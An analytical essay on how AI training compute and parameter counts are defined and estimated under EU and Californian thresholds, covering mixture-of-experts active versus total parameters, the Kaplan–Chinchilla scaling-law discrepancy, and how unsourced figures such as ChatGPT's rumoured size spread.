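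California's shorter definition covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). That list does not include synthetic data generation, which a developer could reasonably argue is not part of a training run. New York's amendment aligned key definitions with California's, so the same stages should count there.

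Both states count "integer or floating-point operations", while the AI Act counts only floating-point ones. The difference would matter if a developer trained a large model in integer arithmetic, which is rare today.

The Commission's annex allows developers to leave out the compute that trained the larger "parent" model when they count the compute for a distilled model. However, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a law firm's summary, states that the smaller model inherits the parent's compute. The firm may have relied on a different passage, which treats a developer's later work on a model as part of the same model's lifecycle.

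A company that modifies another company's model takes on a developer's obligations if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for other models.

The one-third rule leaves a gap just above the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and an unrelated company trains it further with 2.9 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.19 × 10²⁵, but neither company has systemic-risk obligations under the compute criteria, because the first used less than 10²⁵ and the second used less than a third of the original compute. If the first company had done all the training itself, it would have had to notify the Commission.

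### How exact the estimate must be

Developers must estimate their compute before the main training run begins and keep tracking it afterwards. They may use either standard method, as long as they believe the true total is within 30% of the figure they report. A developer that reports 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore have used 10²⁵ FLOP and still have followed the guidelines.

The count excludes operations that the chips repeat to save memory. A developer that includes them by mistake reports 8ND instead of 6ND, but is still within the permitted error because the excess is 25% of the reported figure.

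The Commission's own examples show how much the choice of method can matter. To justify the 10²³ threshold, the guidelines list eight unnamed models with estimated compute. Model H has 1 billion parameters and took 370,000 chip-hours to train. Assuming that the chips ran at 50% of their peak speed, the Commission estimated 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. By the 6ND formula, a model of that size would need about 108 trillion training tokens to use that much compute, three times as many as any other model on the list.

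Model H matches Meta's Llama 3.2 1B in size and chip-hours. Meta trained that model, which has 1.23 billion parameters, on up to 9 trillion tokens, so 6ND gives about 6.6 × 10²² FLOP. This is a tenth of the Commission's figure and below the threshold that the example was meant to support. Model B, an image generator, reaches 10²³ FLOP at the assumed 50% utilisation, but at 40% it also falls slightly below the threshold, to 8.6 × 10²².

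### A model near the threshold

A hypothetical developer pretrains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens and fine-tunes it on another 100 billion. In reinforcement learning, the model generates 5 trillion tokens and trains on half of them. Part of the pretraining text is private synthetic data from another model with 400 billion active parameters. That model generated 2.5 trillion tokens, and the developer kept half. The developer also spent 10²⁴ FLOP on failed experiments.

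| Stage | Compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | EU guidelines | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.0 | Counted | Counted |
| Fine-tuning | 0.06 | Counted | Counted |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.5 | Counted | Counted |
| Generating synthetic data | 2.0 | Counted | Not listed |
| Failed experiments | 1.0 | Not counted | Not listed |
| Total counted | | 10.6 | 8.6 |

The model is just above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and only because of the synthetic data. If the Commission counted only the text the developer kept, the total would be 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the threshold. The developer could also get below the threshold by publishing the synthetic data, since the compute used to generate it would no longer count.

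An outsider who knew only the parameter and pretraining token counts would estimate 6.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That estimate is close enough to the EU total for Epoch AI's "Confident" label, but the two figures are on opposite sides of the threshold.

If every stage were ten times larger, the EU count would be 1.06 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the Californian count would be 8.6 × 10²⁵, so the model would fall outside California's law. Its developer would report 1.1 × 10²⁶ to the Commission. Anyone who copied that figure into a dataset and compared it with California's threshold would wrongly conclude that the law applied.

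### Whether later stages are too small to matter

In 2024 there was a good case for ignoring these differences. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler recommended that regulators count only pretraining compute. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. They also thought it impractical to remeasure compute after every fine-tuning. They considered the details of the estimation method unimportant because pretraining compute was growing about fourfold a year.

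At that growth rate, an extra 1% equals less than three days of growth, and 14% equals about five weeks. The 5% that reasoning training added for DeepSeek-R1 would also have made little difference. But in July 2025 the AI company xAI presented a chart for its Grok 4 model in which reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pretraining. If a developer does that, a pretraining-only count misses about half the total, which is equivalent to six months of growth. Few developers publish the breakdown, so it is hard to establish how common such a split has become.

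Heim and Koessler also left out later stages because the scaling laws that connect compute with a model's performance came from pretraining. They saw no empirical basis for a threshold on the combined total. This objection still partly holds, because there is no reason to expect an operation used for reinforcement learning to improve a model as much as one used for pretraining. But counting only pretraining would treat two models with the same pretraining compute as equal, even if one had used twice as much compute overall.

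Their practical objection is also weaker now for original developers, who can track a few large training stages much more easily than hundreds of small ones. It still applies to the many companies that make minor changes to other people's models, but the EU's one-third rule excludes most of those companies.

### How many models will cross

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will have passed 10²⁶ (90% intervals). They expect each year to add more models than the one before. If the threshold instead stayed at one tenth of the largest training run, they would expect a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

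A rough calculation shows how errors in compute estimates affect such counts. The geometric midpoints of the two ranges are about 178 models above 10²⁵ and 82 above 10²⁶, so a tenfold higher threshold cuts the count by a factor of about 2.2. If the count falls smoothly between the two thresholds, a factor of 3 in compute changes the count by a factor of about 1.45. If every estimate in a dataset were three times too high, it would show about 118 models above 10²⁶ instead of 82. If every estimate were three times too low, it would show about 122 above 10²⁵ instead of 178.

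Independent errors distort the total count much less. If each estimate has a 90% chance of being within a factor of 3, some models wrongly appear above the threshold and others wrongly appear below it, so the expected count rises by only about 3%. A forecaster can tolerate this error, but a regulator needs to know which models are above the threshold, and the errors do not cancel out for any individual model.

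### The dispute over thresholds

Critics doubt that training compute identifies dangerous models. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) argues that policymakers chose the thresholds arbitrarily and inconsistently, with some proposals using 10²⁵ operations and others 10²⁶. It also argues that specialised models can outperform much larger ones. On a test of identifying objects in images, a model with 170 million parameters scored 81.7, while one with 3 billion scored 73.4.

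The EU's 10²⁵ threshold applies only to general-purpose models, so a narrow model for analysing images would be outside its scope at any size. This makes the example a weaker objection to the EU's law than it first appears. The example does show that a dangerous specialised model could need other rules, as Heim and Koessler accept.

Gupta and colleagues also argue that a fixed threshold goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. Their example is a series of image classifiers whose accuracy rose from 81.8% to 84.4% in less than a year, while the operations needed to process one image fell by 42%, from 17.6 billion to 10.2 billion. The laws, however, count the operations for a whole training run, so the example shows a similar fall in training compute only if the developers trained the models on similar numbers of images.

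If developers can reach the same ability with less compute each year, increasingly capable models will fit under a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Heim and Koessler treat this as a reason to lower thresholds over time. They also see reasons to raise them, since cheaper compute brings smaller companies into scope and models just above the threshold may turn out to pose little risk.

Supporters of compute thresholds mainly reply to critics that a threshold should serve only as a first filter. Compute is a crude proxy for risk because it predicts a model's training error, which predicts its abilities, which predict its risks, and each of these predictions is imperfect. But a developer can easily calculate compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities. Regulators can use the threshold to decide which models to examine, and then use evaluations to decide which safeguards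 to require.

The AI Act partly follows this design. The developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations can argue that the model is not among the most capable, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent. However, the developer must still meet the obligations while the Commission considers its objection.

Describing compute thresholds as a first filter is a weaker defence against the complaint that they miss dangerous models than against the complaint that they catch harmless ones. Regulators can clear a harmless model after examining it, but they may never examine a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. The EU's power to designate such models helps only if someone notices them by other means.

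## Parameter counts: total, active and embedding

The 6ND estimate of training compute requires a parameter count, but researchers count parameters in three ways. The total count includes every parameter, while the active count includes only those that process a given token. The total can be more than 20 times the active count. The non-embedding count excludes the embedding tables, which convert tokens into lists of numbers and back. How researchers counted embeddings contributed to influential but mistaken advice on how large a model should be.

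### Total and active parameters

A dense model uses nearly all its parameters for every token, so its total and active counts are almost equal. Many of the largest open models instead use a mixture-of-experts design, in which layers contain many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The developer has to store every expert, but the chips only do the arithmetic for the chosen ones.

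*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters for DeepSeek-V3, the base model of DeepSeek-R1. Readers can recompute both numbers from the layer-by-layer list in *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025). Of the model's 61 layers, 58 contain 257 experts of 44 million parameters each, and each token passes through nine experts in each of these layers.

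| Billions of parameters | Total | Active |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in 58 layers | 656.5 | 23.0 |
| Attention in 61 layers | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Ordinary feed-forward blocks in 3 layers | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Routers | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Output table | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Input embedding table | 0.9 | – |
| Sum | 671.0 | 36.6 |

Counting active instead of total parameters can reverse a ranking of models by size. DeepSeek-V3 has 1.7 times as many total parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta, but only an eleventh as many active parameters.

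Estimates of training compute should use the active count. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of language models, lists 14.8 trillion training tokens for DeepSeek-V3. The two counts then give

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

6 × 671 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² = 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The second result is 18 times too high and would put the model well above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek's hardware could not have done that much computation. Even at the chip's peak speed for 8-bit numbers, about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, 2.8 million chip-hours allow only 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

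*Open-Source Speed Demon* reports that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, an open model from 2026, has 120 billion total and 12 billion active parameters and was trained on 25 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the active count and 1.8 × 10²⁵ with the total, so using the total would wrongly put this model too above the EU's threshold.

Epoch AI estimates a model's size by adding up the parameters in all its layers, but counts only the active experts when it estimates compute. Anyone who estimates compute by multiplying Epoch's parameter counts by its token counts will therefore get wrong figures for mixture-of-experts models.

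The error from using total rather than active parameters has also grown over time. DBRX, which Databricks released in March 2024, has 132 billion total and 36 billion active parameters, a ratio of 3.7, according to Tramel's *synthetic pretraining tracker*, a list of open-weight models. For Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives 2.8 trillion and 104 billion, a ratio of 27. If true training compute grew 4x a year between the two models, someone who estimated it from total parameters would find growth of about 9.4x a year.

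A model's total parameter count can grow while the arithmetic per token stays the same. The Korean model A.X K1 has 519 billion total parameters and 33 billion active ones, according to *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026). For the next version, A.X K2, its developers raised the number of experts per layer from 192 to 256. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) lists 688 billion total parameters, a third more, but still 33 billion active.

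### What developers include in each count

Developers also disagree about what belongs in the active count. A model looks up one row of the input embedding table for each token it reads, which takes almost no arithmetic, so Nvidia leaves that table out. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives 3.31 billion active parameters under Nvidia's convention and 3.75 billion with the input table, a difference of 13%. *KITE* (2026), a paper on enlarging language models, leaves out both the input and output tables, although the model multiplies by the whole output table whenever it predicts a token.

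Some models have more than one active parameter count. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists "8B/16B" for a single model. A dataset with one field for active parameters would have room for only one of these figures, and which one was recorded would change an estimate of training compute by a factor of two.

The total can also be ambiguous. *DeepInfer-Mac* (2026), a paper about running a large DeepSeek model on a laptop, found 748 billion parameters in the model's text component. DeepSeek gives 552 billion for the backbone, which excludes 197 billion entries in a lookup table called Engram. With the optional components for drafting text and processing images, the model has 763 billion parameters. Each of these totals is correct under some definition, but an earlier count of 755 billion was wrong because it included 6 billion scale factors, which belong to the compressed storage format.

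### How a definition changed a scaling law

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. Researchers describe the best choice with a scaling law. If N is the best number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and C the compute, then

N ∝ Cᵃ and D ∝ C¹⁻ᵃ

The two exponents add up to one because compute is proportional to N × D.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimated that the best model size grows in proportion to compute raised to the power of about 0.73. A developer with ten times as much compute should then make the model 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice. OpenAI trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, and DeepMind trained the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on the same amount.

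For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models to estimate the exponent *a*, which relates the optimal model size to compute. Three methods gave estimates of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. An exponent of 0.5 means that model size and training text should grow by the same factor, 3.2 for a tenfold increase in compute. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used about the same compute as Gopher and outperformed it on a wide range of tasks.

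Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that Kaplan and colleagues had mishandled the learning rate, which sets how much each training update changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a training run. Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule for all their models, so a run measured partway through had not yet benefited from the lower rates.

Two papers from 2024 found a different main cause. Kaplan and colleagues had left the embedding tables out of both the model size and the compute. They did this because nearly all the models then fell on one line, whereas models of equal size but different depth seemed to follow different trends when embeddings were included.

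Excluding embedding parameters mattered because many of Kaplan and colleagues' models were tiny. With their vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a model with two layers of width 128 has 0.39 million parameters in its layers and 6.4 million in its token embedding table. Their compute formula omits the final multiplication by this table, which in this small model takes 16 times as much arithmetic as the part the formula counts. In a model with 48 layers of width 1,600, the shape of OpenAI's GPT-2, the omitted part is only about 5% of the counted part.

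Small models therefore appeared to need much less compute than they did, and the best model for a small compute budget appeared smaller than it should have. This distortion almost disappeared at large budgets, so a line fitted across small and large budgets rises too steeply.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, calculated the size of this effect. If a model's depth grows in proportion to its width, its layers' parameters grow with the cube of the width, while its embeddings grow only with the width itself. From the models in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper, they estimated

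total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N is the non-embedding count. By this formula, embeddings make up half of a model with 10 million non-embedding parameters, 18% of one with 100 million, and less than 5% of one with 1 billion.

Pearce and Song then used Hoffmann and colleagues' equation for a model's loss, its average prediction error, to simulate training runs over the range of sizes that Kaplan and colleagues had used. With embeddings excluded, the simulated exponent was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published version of the equation they used. They also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out embeddings. Both exponents came from the same training runs, which is strong evidence that the definition alone can produce the gap.

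The definition also affected forecasts of how loss falls with compute. Kaplan and colleagues had found that loss falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.057. Hoffmann and colleagues' equivalent exponent is 0.155 or 0.178, but it applies only to the part of the loss that training can remove. Pearce and Song got 0.066 to 0.069 from the Hoffmann equation after excluding embeddings, using small models and dropping the constant for irreducible loss.

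Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, investigated the gap with more than 900 training runs. They imitated Kaplan and colleagues' setup, then corrected one feature at a time. On RefinedWeb, a dataset of web text, the exponent fell as follows.

| Setup | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Imitation of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.835 |
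| Output layer's arithmetic counted | 0.706 |
| Warm-up also shortened | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate decay also matched to each run | 0.571 |
| Training settings tuned instead, with no decay | 0.497 |

Warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan and colleagues used a warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which was too long for small ones. Small models needed extra text to get past it, which made the best model at low compute budgets look smaller. Porian and colleagues set the number of warm-up tokens equal to the number of parameters. For the last step in the table, they tuned the learning rate and the batch size (the amount of text behind each update) for each model size. With the original batches, the small models had received only a few hundred updates.

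The two papers agree that the missing output arithmetic was a major cause, and both reached about 0.5 without lowering the learning rate during training. Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation was therefore mostly wrong, although lowering the learning rate does improve the models.

Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap to the definition combined with small models, and consider other differences minor. But in Porian and colleagues' experiments, the definition accounts for 0.13 of a total fall of 0.34 in the exponent. Part of the disagreement arises because Pearce and Song explain Kaplan and colleagues' adjusted exponent of 0.73, while Porian and colleagues start near the raw value of 0.88. Kaplan and colleagues made the adjustment to account for their large batches.

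This does not settle the matter, because Porian and colleagues could also reproduce the adjusted value. With tuned settings, they got 0.717 when they restored both the old compute count and the long warm-up, whereas Pearce and Song got a similar value in simulation from the count alone. Pearce and Song's simulated models went down to 790 parameters, far smaller than any in Porian and colleagues' experiments, and embeddings have the greatest effect in the smallest models. Porian and colleagues' work is better evidence for the relative size of the causes, since they roughly matched Kaplan and colleagues' compute, while Pearce and Song's trained models used about a thousandth as much.

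Pearce and Song recommend reporting total parameters. Porian and colleagues count the output table but not the input embeddings. The two rules give nearly the same count for models that use one table for both, as Kaplan and colleagues' did. If the tables are separate, Porian and colleagues' rule reflects compute more accurately, because looking up an input takes almost no arithmetic.

Hoffmann and colleagues' own parameter counts have problems too. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, recalculated the size of 50 models from their published dimensions, and none matched the count Hoffmann and colleagues reported. The average difference was 7.4% and the largest was 15.2%, but correcting the counts barely changed the scaling law.

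Those differences had little effect because the error was nearly the same proportion of every model's size. Adding the same number of parameters to every model distorts the results more. An extra 40 million would nearly double the smallest model, which has 42 million parameters, but hardly change one with 16 billion. When Schaeffer and colleagues added or subtracted up to 40 million, the exponent that links loss to model size ranged from 0.20 (parameters subtracted) to 0.48 (parameters added). With the other exponents roughly unchanged, a would be about 0.65 at the first value and 0.43 at the second. Leaving out embeddings also subtracts parameters, and it raised Kaplan and colleagues' estimate of a.

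### The faulty fit behind Chinchilla

The lowest of Hoffmann and colleagues' three estimates, 0.46, came from fitting an equation for loss to all their training runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The other two terms are the extra loss from a limited model and limited text. Minimising L for a fixed amount of compute gives a = β/(α + β).

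This estimate did not agree well with the others. For Gopher's compute budget, the equation implied an optimal model size of 40 billion parameters, but Hoffmann and colleagues gave Chinchilla 70 billion. They had not published the results of the individual runs, so outsiders could not simply repeat the fit.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the data from a chart in the original Chinchilla paper. The PDF stored the chart as drawing instructions, including the exact position and colour of each point. The position gave the model's size and compute, and the colour gave its loss to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs and left out five that had very little training text and unusually high loss, although including those five did not change their main conclusions.

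Their new fit gave a = 0.513, compared with 0.454 in the original equation, and made the third method agree with the other two. At Chinchilla's scale, the optimal ratio is about 70 training tokens per parameter under the original equation and about 20 under the new one, which is the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used. For Gopher's compute budget, the new equation gives an optimal model size of about 72 billion parameters.

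The original confidence interval for a, from 0.454 to 0.455, was also implausibly narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues had probably used fewer than 500. The new interval was about 50 times wider.

A lead author on Hoffmann and colleagues' paper later confirmed that the cause was averaging the fitting error over the runs instead of summing it, which made the fitting program stop before it reached the best values. The same fault affected the confidence interval. The team had estimated uncertainty by refitting the equation to many random samples of the runs, but the program stopped close to its starting point each time, so the results barely varied.

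Rounding caused a separate error. The paper prints β as 0.28, while a comment in its source file gives 0.2849. For a model trained on 100 billion tokens, the rounded value makes the data term about 13% too large. The printed equation therefore gives worse predictions than Hoffmann and colleagues' unrounded fit.

Errors in Besiroglu and colleagues' reading of the chart are unlikely to explain their wider interval. In *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, Sun and Xiao (2026) used a program to recover 115 runs from the vector graphics in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper. They found an exponent of about 0.50 and an interval more than 40 times wider than the original. Both reanalyses use Hoffmann and colleagues' training runs, so they test the fit but not the experiments. Porian and colleagues' new runs provide more independent support for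 0.5.

For training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected scaling law is still consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

The rule of 20 training tokens per parameter is also ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models, because Hoffmann and colleagues derived it from dense models. Tramel divides training tokens by total parameters, while *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), a study of mixture-of-experts designs, applies the rule to active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 22 training tokens per total parameter, which is close to the rule, but 400 per active parameter.

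### What a chart of model size can show

Many of the largest closed models are missing from size charts, so the recent part of a chart mostly describes open-weight models. Its newest points can reflect a change in which models companies release. In August 2026, Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion total and 95 billion active parameters. It was the first model in the company's Max tier with downloadable weights, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. A chart of open models would show this release as a jump in Alibaba's model size, even if earlier Max models had been just as large.

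The trend in model size depends on whether total or active parameters are counted. From GPT-3 in 2020 to Kimi K3 in 2026, total parameters rose 16-fold, from 175 billion to 2.8 trillion, while active parameters fell by about 40%, from 175 billion to 104 billion. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* shows both counts side by side, so the difference is visible.

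A model's total parameter count is a reasonable guide to how much memory it needs, and its active parameter count is a reasonable guide to how much arithmetic it takes to produce each token. Calculating training compute from either count also requires the number of training tokens, which some developers withhold even when they release the weights. According to Tramel's list, xAI withheld this number for Grok-1.

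Size is also a poor measure of ability across generations. In DeepSeek's tests, V4.1-Flash, with 8 or 16 billion active parameters, performed about as well as V4-Pro, which has 49 billion according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). A chart of open models can show how their developers divide parameters between storage and computation. It can show the size of the leading closed models only if the developers of closed models make similar choices, and outside estimates are too unreliable to confirm that they do. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) used a method based on factual recall and estimated V4-Pro at about a tenth of its true size.

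## Figures without a traceable source

Developers of closed models rarely publish a parameter count or a training budget, so many of the numbers in circulation began as estimates. An estimate does little harm while readers can see that it is an estimate, where it came from, what it assumes and what it covers. When any of this information is lost, people start to cite the number as a fact, and a later correction seldom reaches everyone who has copied it.

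### ChatGPT's 20 billion parameters

*CodeFusion* (Singh, Cambronero and colleagues, October 2023) presented a small Microsoft model that writes computer code. A table comparing it with larger systems listed ChatGPT at 20 billion parameters. OpenAI had not published ChatGPT's size, and its earlier model GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters.

The news site The Decoder called the figure a "leak" in *GPT-3.5 might be a strong example of the efficiency potential*. The site inferred that OpenAI had heavily compressed GPT-3, and that a model's size probably matters less than its data and training. The figure looked credible partly because Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and might have had inside knowledge.

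Singh and colleagues withdrew the paper four days after posting it. In the withdrawal notice, they call the figure "inappropriately sourced conjecture" from a web article they had failed to cite, and state that they had no direct knowledge of ChatGPT's size. In *Clearing up confusion*, the pseudonymous developer SomeOddCodeGuy followed the notice's link to a Forbes article from February 2023. The article appeared before OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model to which readers later applied the figure.

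The paper gave no source for the figure. A citation would have shown readers that it came from a magazine and not from Microsoft's dealings with OpenAI. The paper's results did not depend on the figure, so removing it did not affect them. Singh and colleagues published the paper at a conference that December, and the Korean blogger xdots (2023) found that the copy on Microsoft's website gave ChatGPT's size as "Unknown". The Decoder's article has no note of the withdrawal.

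### Closed-model sizes in MEDEC

A year later, another paper with Microsoft authors put ChatGPT at about 175 billion parameters, nearly nine times as many. In *MEDEC*, Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024) tested how well language models find errors in clinical notes. They listed approximate sizes for several closed models, including 200 billion for GPT-4o and 1.76 trillion for GPT-4. Below the list, they explained that developers had not disclosed several of the exact numbers and that most of the figures were estimates, given for context. In a revised version from January 2025, they added that they took the sizes from public articles, and cited five web sources.

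In April 2025, the blogger Kellogg announced in *Bluesky Thread* (2025) that a Microsoft paper had listed the "previously unknown" sizes of popular closed models, and suggested that this was an accidental leak. Kellogg copied seven sizes and kept the approximation sign on only one. The source was available, but the text of the post left out the warning that the sizes are unconfirmed estimates from public articles. The post included an image of the list, and the image's description mentions that warning.

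MEDEC's five web sources include LifeArchitect.ai, which publishes *Models Table*, a list of more than 800 language models. *Models Table* cites MEDEC as evidence that Microsoft trusts the table. Both give a figure of 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o, but the figures may come from a single source, so their agreement may not be independent confirmation.

Erdil's *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, an article for Epoch AI, also estimates that GPT-4o has about 200 billion parameters, and warns that the figure could be off by a factor of 2. The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* reports that Epoch AI based its estimates on performance metrics, and gives 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Language Models for Code Optimization* (2025), a survey, lists GPT-4o at about 1.8 trillion. It lists GPT-4 Turbo at the same size, which is also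 the rumoured size of the original GPT-4, so the survey may have carried that number over to the newer models.

| Billions of parameters | Ben Abacha and colleagues | *Models Table* | Erdil | *Language Models for Code Optimization* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 200 | 200 | 200 | 1,800 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | – | 70 | – | 1,800 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 175 | 400 | 400 | – |
| o1-preview | 300 | 200 | – | – |
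| GPT-4o mini | 8 | 8 | – | – |

The published sizes for GPT-4o differ by a factor of 9, and those for GPT-4 Turbo by a factor of 26. Sources agree on the size of GPT-4o mini, but even that agreement is doubtful. *Models Table* defines its size column as total parameters. *Can Language Models Play the Wikipedia Game?* (2026) cites a Reddit post for its size estimates, and the post's title argues for about 8 billion *active* parameters. If the figure came from that post, someone has turned an active count into a total, and the model could be many times larger.

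Tests of the models themselves have not settled these disagreements. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) uses models' recall of well-known texts to set a lower bound on their size. For GPT-4o the bound is 111 billion parameters, which is compatible with both 200 billion and 1.8 trillion. Size estimates based on factual recall can also change depending on whether a model reasons before answering, even though its actual size stays the same. In the results of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rises from 57% to 66% when the model reasons first, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's falls from 73% to 62%.

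Some researchers have kept MEDEC's label of the sizes as estimates. *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?* (2026) repeats the sizes of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and identifies them as third-party estimates. It gives no size for Claude Sonnet 4 and two Gemini 1.5 models, on the grounds that there is no "citable estimate", although *Models Table* lists 200 billion parameters for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The GPT-4o estimates were apparently considered citable because Ben Abacha and colleagues had published them in a paper, whereas the Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate was on a website.

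### The emissions of an architecture search

In 2019, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum estimated the emissions from Google's search for the Evolved Transformer, in which a program tried many variants of the Transformer design. They estimated the equivalent of 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about five times the lifetime emissions of an average American car, including fuel. Patterson and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, found this about 88 times too high and put the figure at 3.2 tonnes.

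To save time and money, Google had tested the variants on a small stand-in task and then enlarged only the best designs. Strubell and colleagues' main mistake was to assume that the whole search had used full-size models. According to Patterson and colleagues, this made the energy estimate 18.7 times too high, even for an organisation with average equipment.

The remaining factor of 4.7 (88 / 18.7) comes from Google's more efficient chips and data centres. Strubell and colleagues worked outside Google and used typical values, which would have been reasonable for a search run by an ordinary organisation. The frequently quoted factor of 88 therefore combines a misunderstanding of the method with a difference in efficiency between Google and the average organisation.

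The number also changed meaning as it spread. A 2019 MIT Technology Review headline applied the comparison with five cars to training a single AI model, and some later papers also treated the search as the training of a single model. But Patterson and colleagues explain that developers generally run such a search once for each combination of problem area and set of possible designs, not for every model. They calculate that using the Evolved Transformer instead of the ordinary Transformer to train Meena, a Google chatbot, saved 48.5 tonnes, 15 times what the search had emitted.

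In 2022 Patterson was still correcting the figure. Training the model that the search had found emitted only about 2.4 kilograms, roughly 120,000 times less than the 284 tonnes that people were quoting. Replacing 284 tonnes with 3.2, the emissions of the search, would still have left the figure roughly 1,300 times too high for anyone using it as the emissions of one training run.

An estimate is much easier to reuse when its inputs come with it. *Primer* (2021), a paper on a later architecture search at Google, starts from the 3.2 tonnes and adjusts for three differences to reach 2.06 tonnes: slightly fewer chip-days, a more efficient data centre and cleaner electricity. The same adjustments applied to the original 284 tonnes would have given about 183, so the new estimate would have been too high by the same factor as the old one.

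### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

The cost of DeepSeek-V3 has a clear source. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists the chip-hours for pretraining, for extending the length of text that the model can handle, and for post-training, then multiplies the total by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour:

(2,664,000 + 119,000 + 5,000) × $2 = $5,576,000

DeepSeek trained the model on its own cluster, so this figure is the price of renting similar chips, not what the company paid. The report also states that the figure covers only the official training run. It excludes salaries, earlier research, and ablation experiments, in which developers change one part of a design or dataset to measure its effect.

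Many people who repeated the figure left out its scope. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, compares $5.6 million for DeepSeek-V3 with estimates of $50 million to $100 million for GPT-4, and concludes that DeepSeek-V3 was far more cost-efficient. That comparison is sound only if the GPT-4 estimates also cover a single run at rental prices, which the review does not establish. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) says DeepSeek-V3 "purportedly" cost about 5% of what OpenAI spent to train GPT-4o, which implies about $110 million for GPT-4o. OpenAI has not published that cost, and the number is close to the usual figure for GPT-4, so the paper may name the wrong model. The scope of its comparison is also uncertain.

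The 2025 report on *Olmo 3*, a family of open models, shows some of the compute that a final-run figure can omit. For one stage of fine-tuning, the developers tried four learning rates in parallel, using 256 chips for each over 36 hours. Three quarters of the resulting 36,864 chip-hours went into versions they did not choose. DeepSeek's entry for all of post-training is 5,000 chip-hours. The two projects are too different to infer how much compute DeepSeek used on discarded versions, but discarded versions can easily take more compute than the one a developer keeps.

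The report on Olmo 3 describes how long the main stages took, including evaluations and delays from unstable hardware, and gives an equivalent rental cost of $2.75 million for comparison. Elapsed time leaves out the research that produced the training recipe, and it can't be converted to compute without the number of chips used at each stage.

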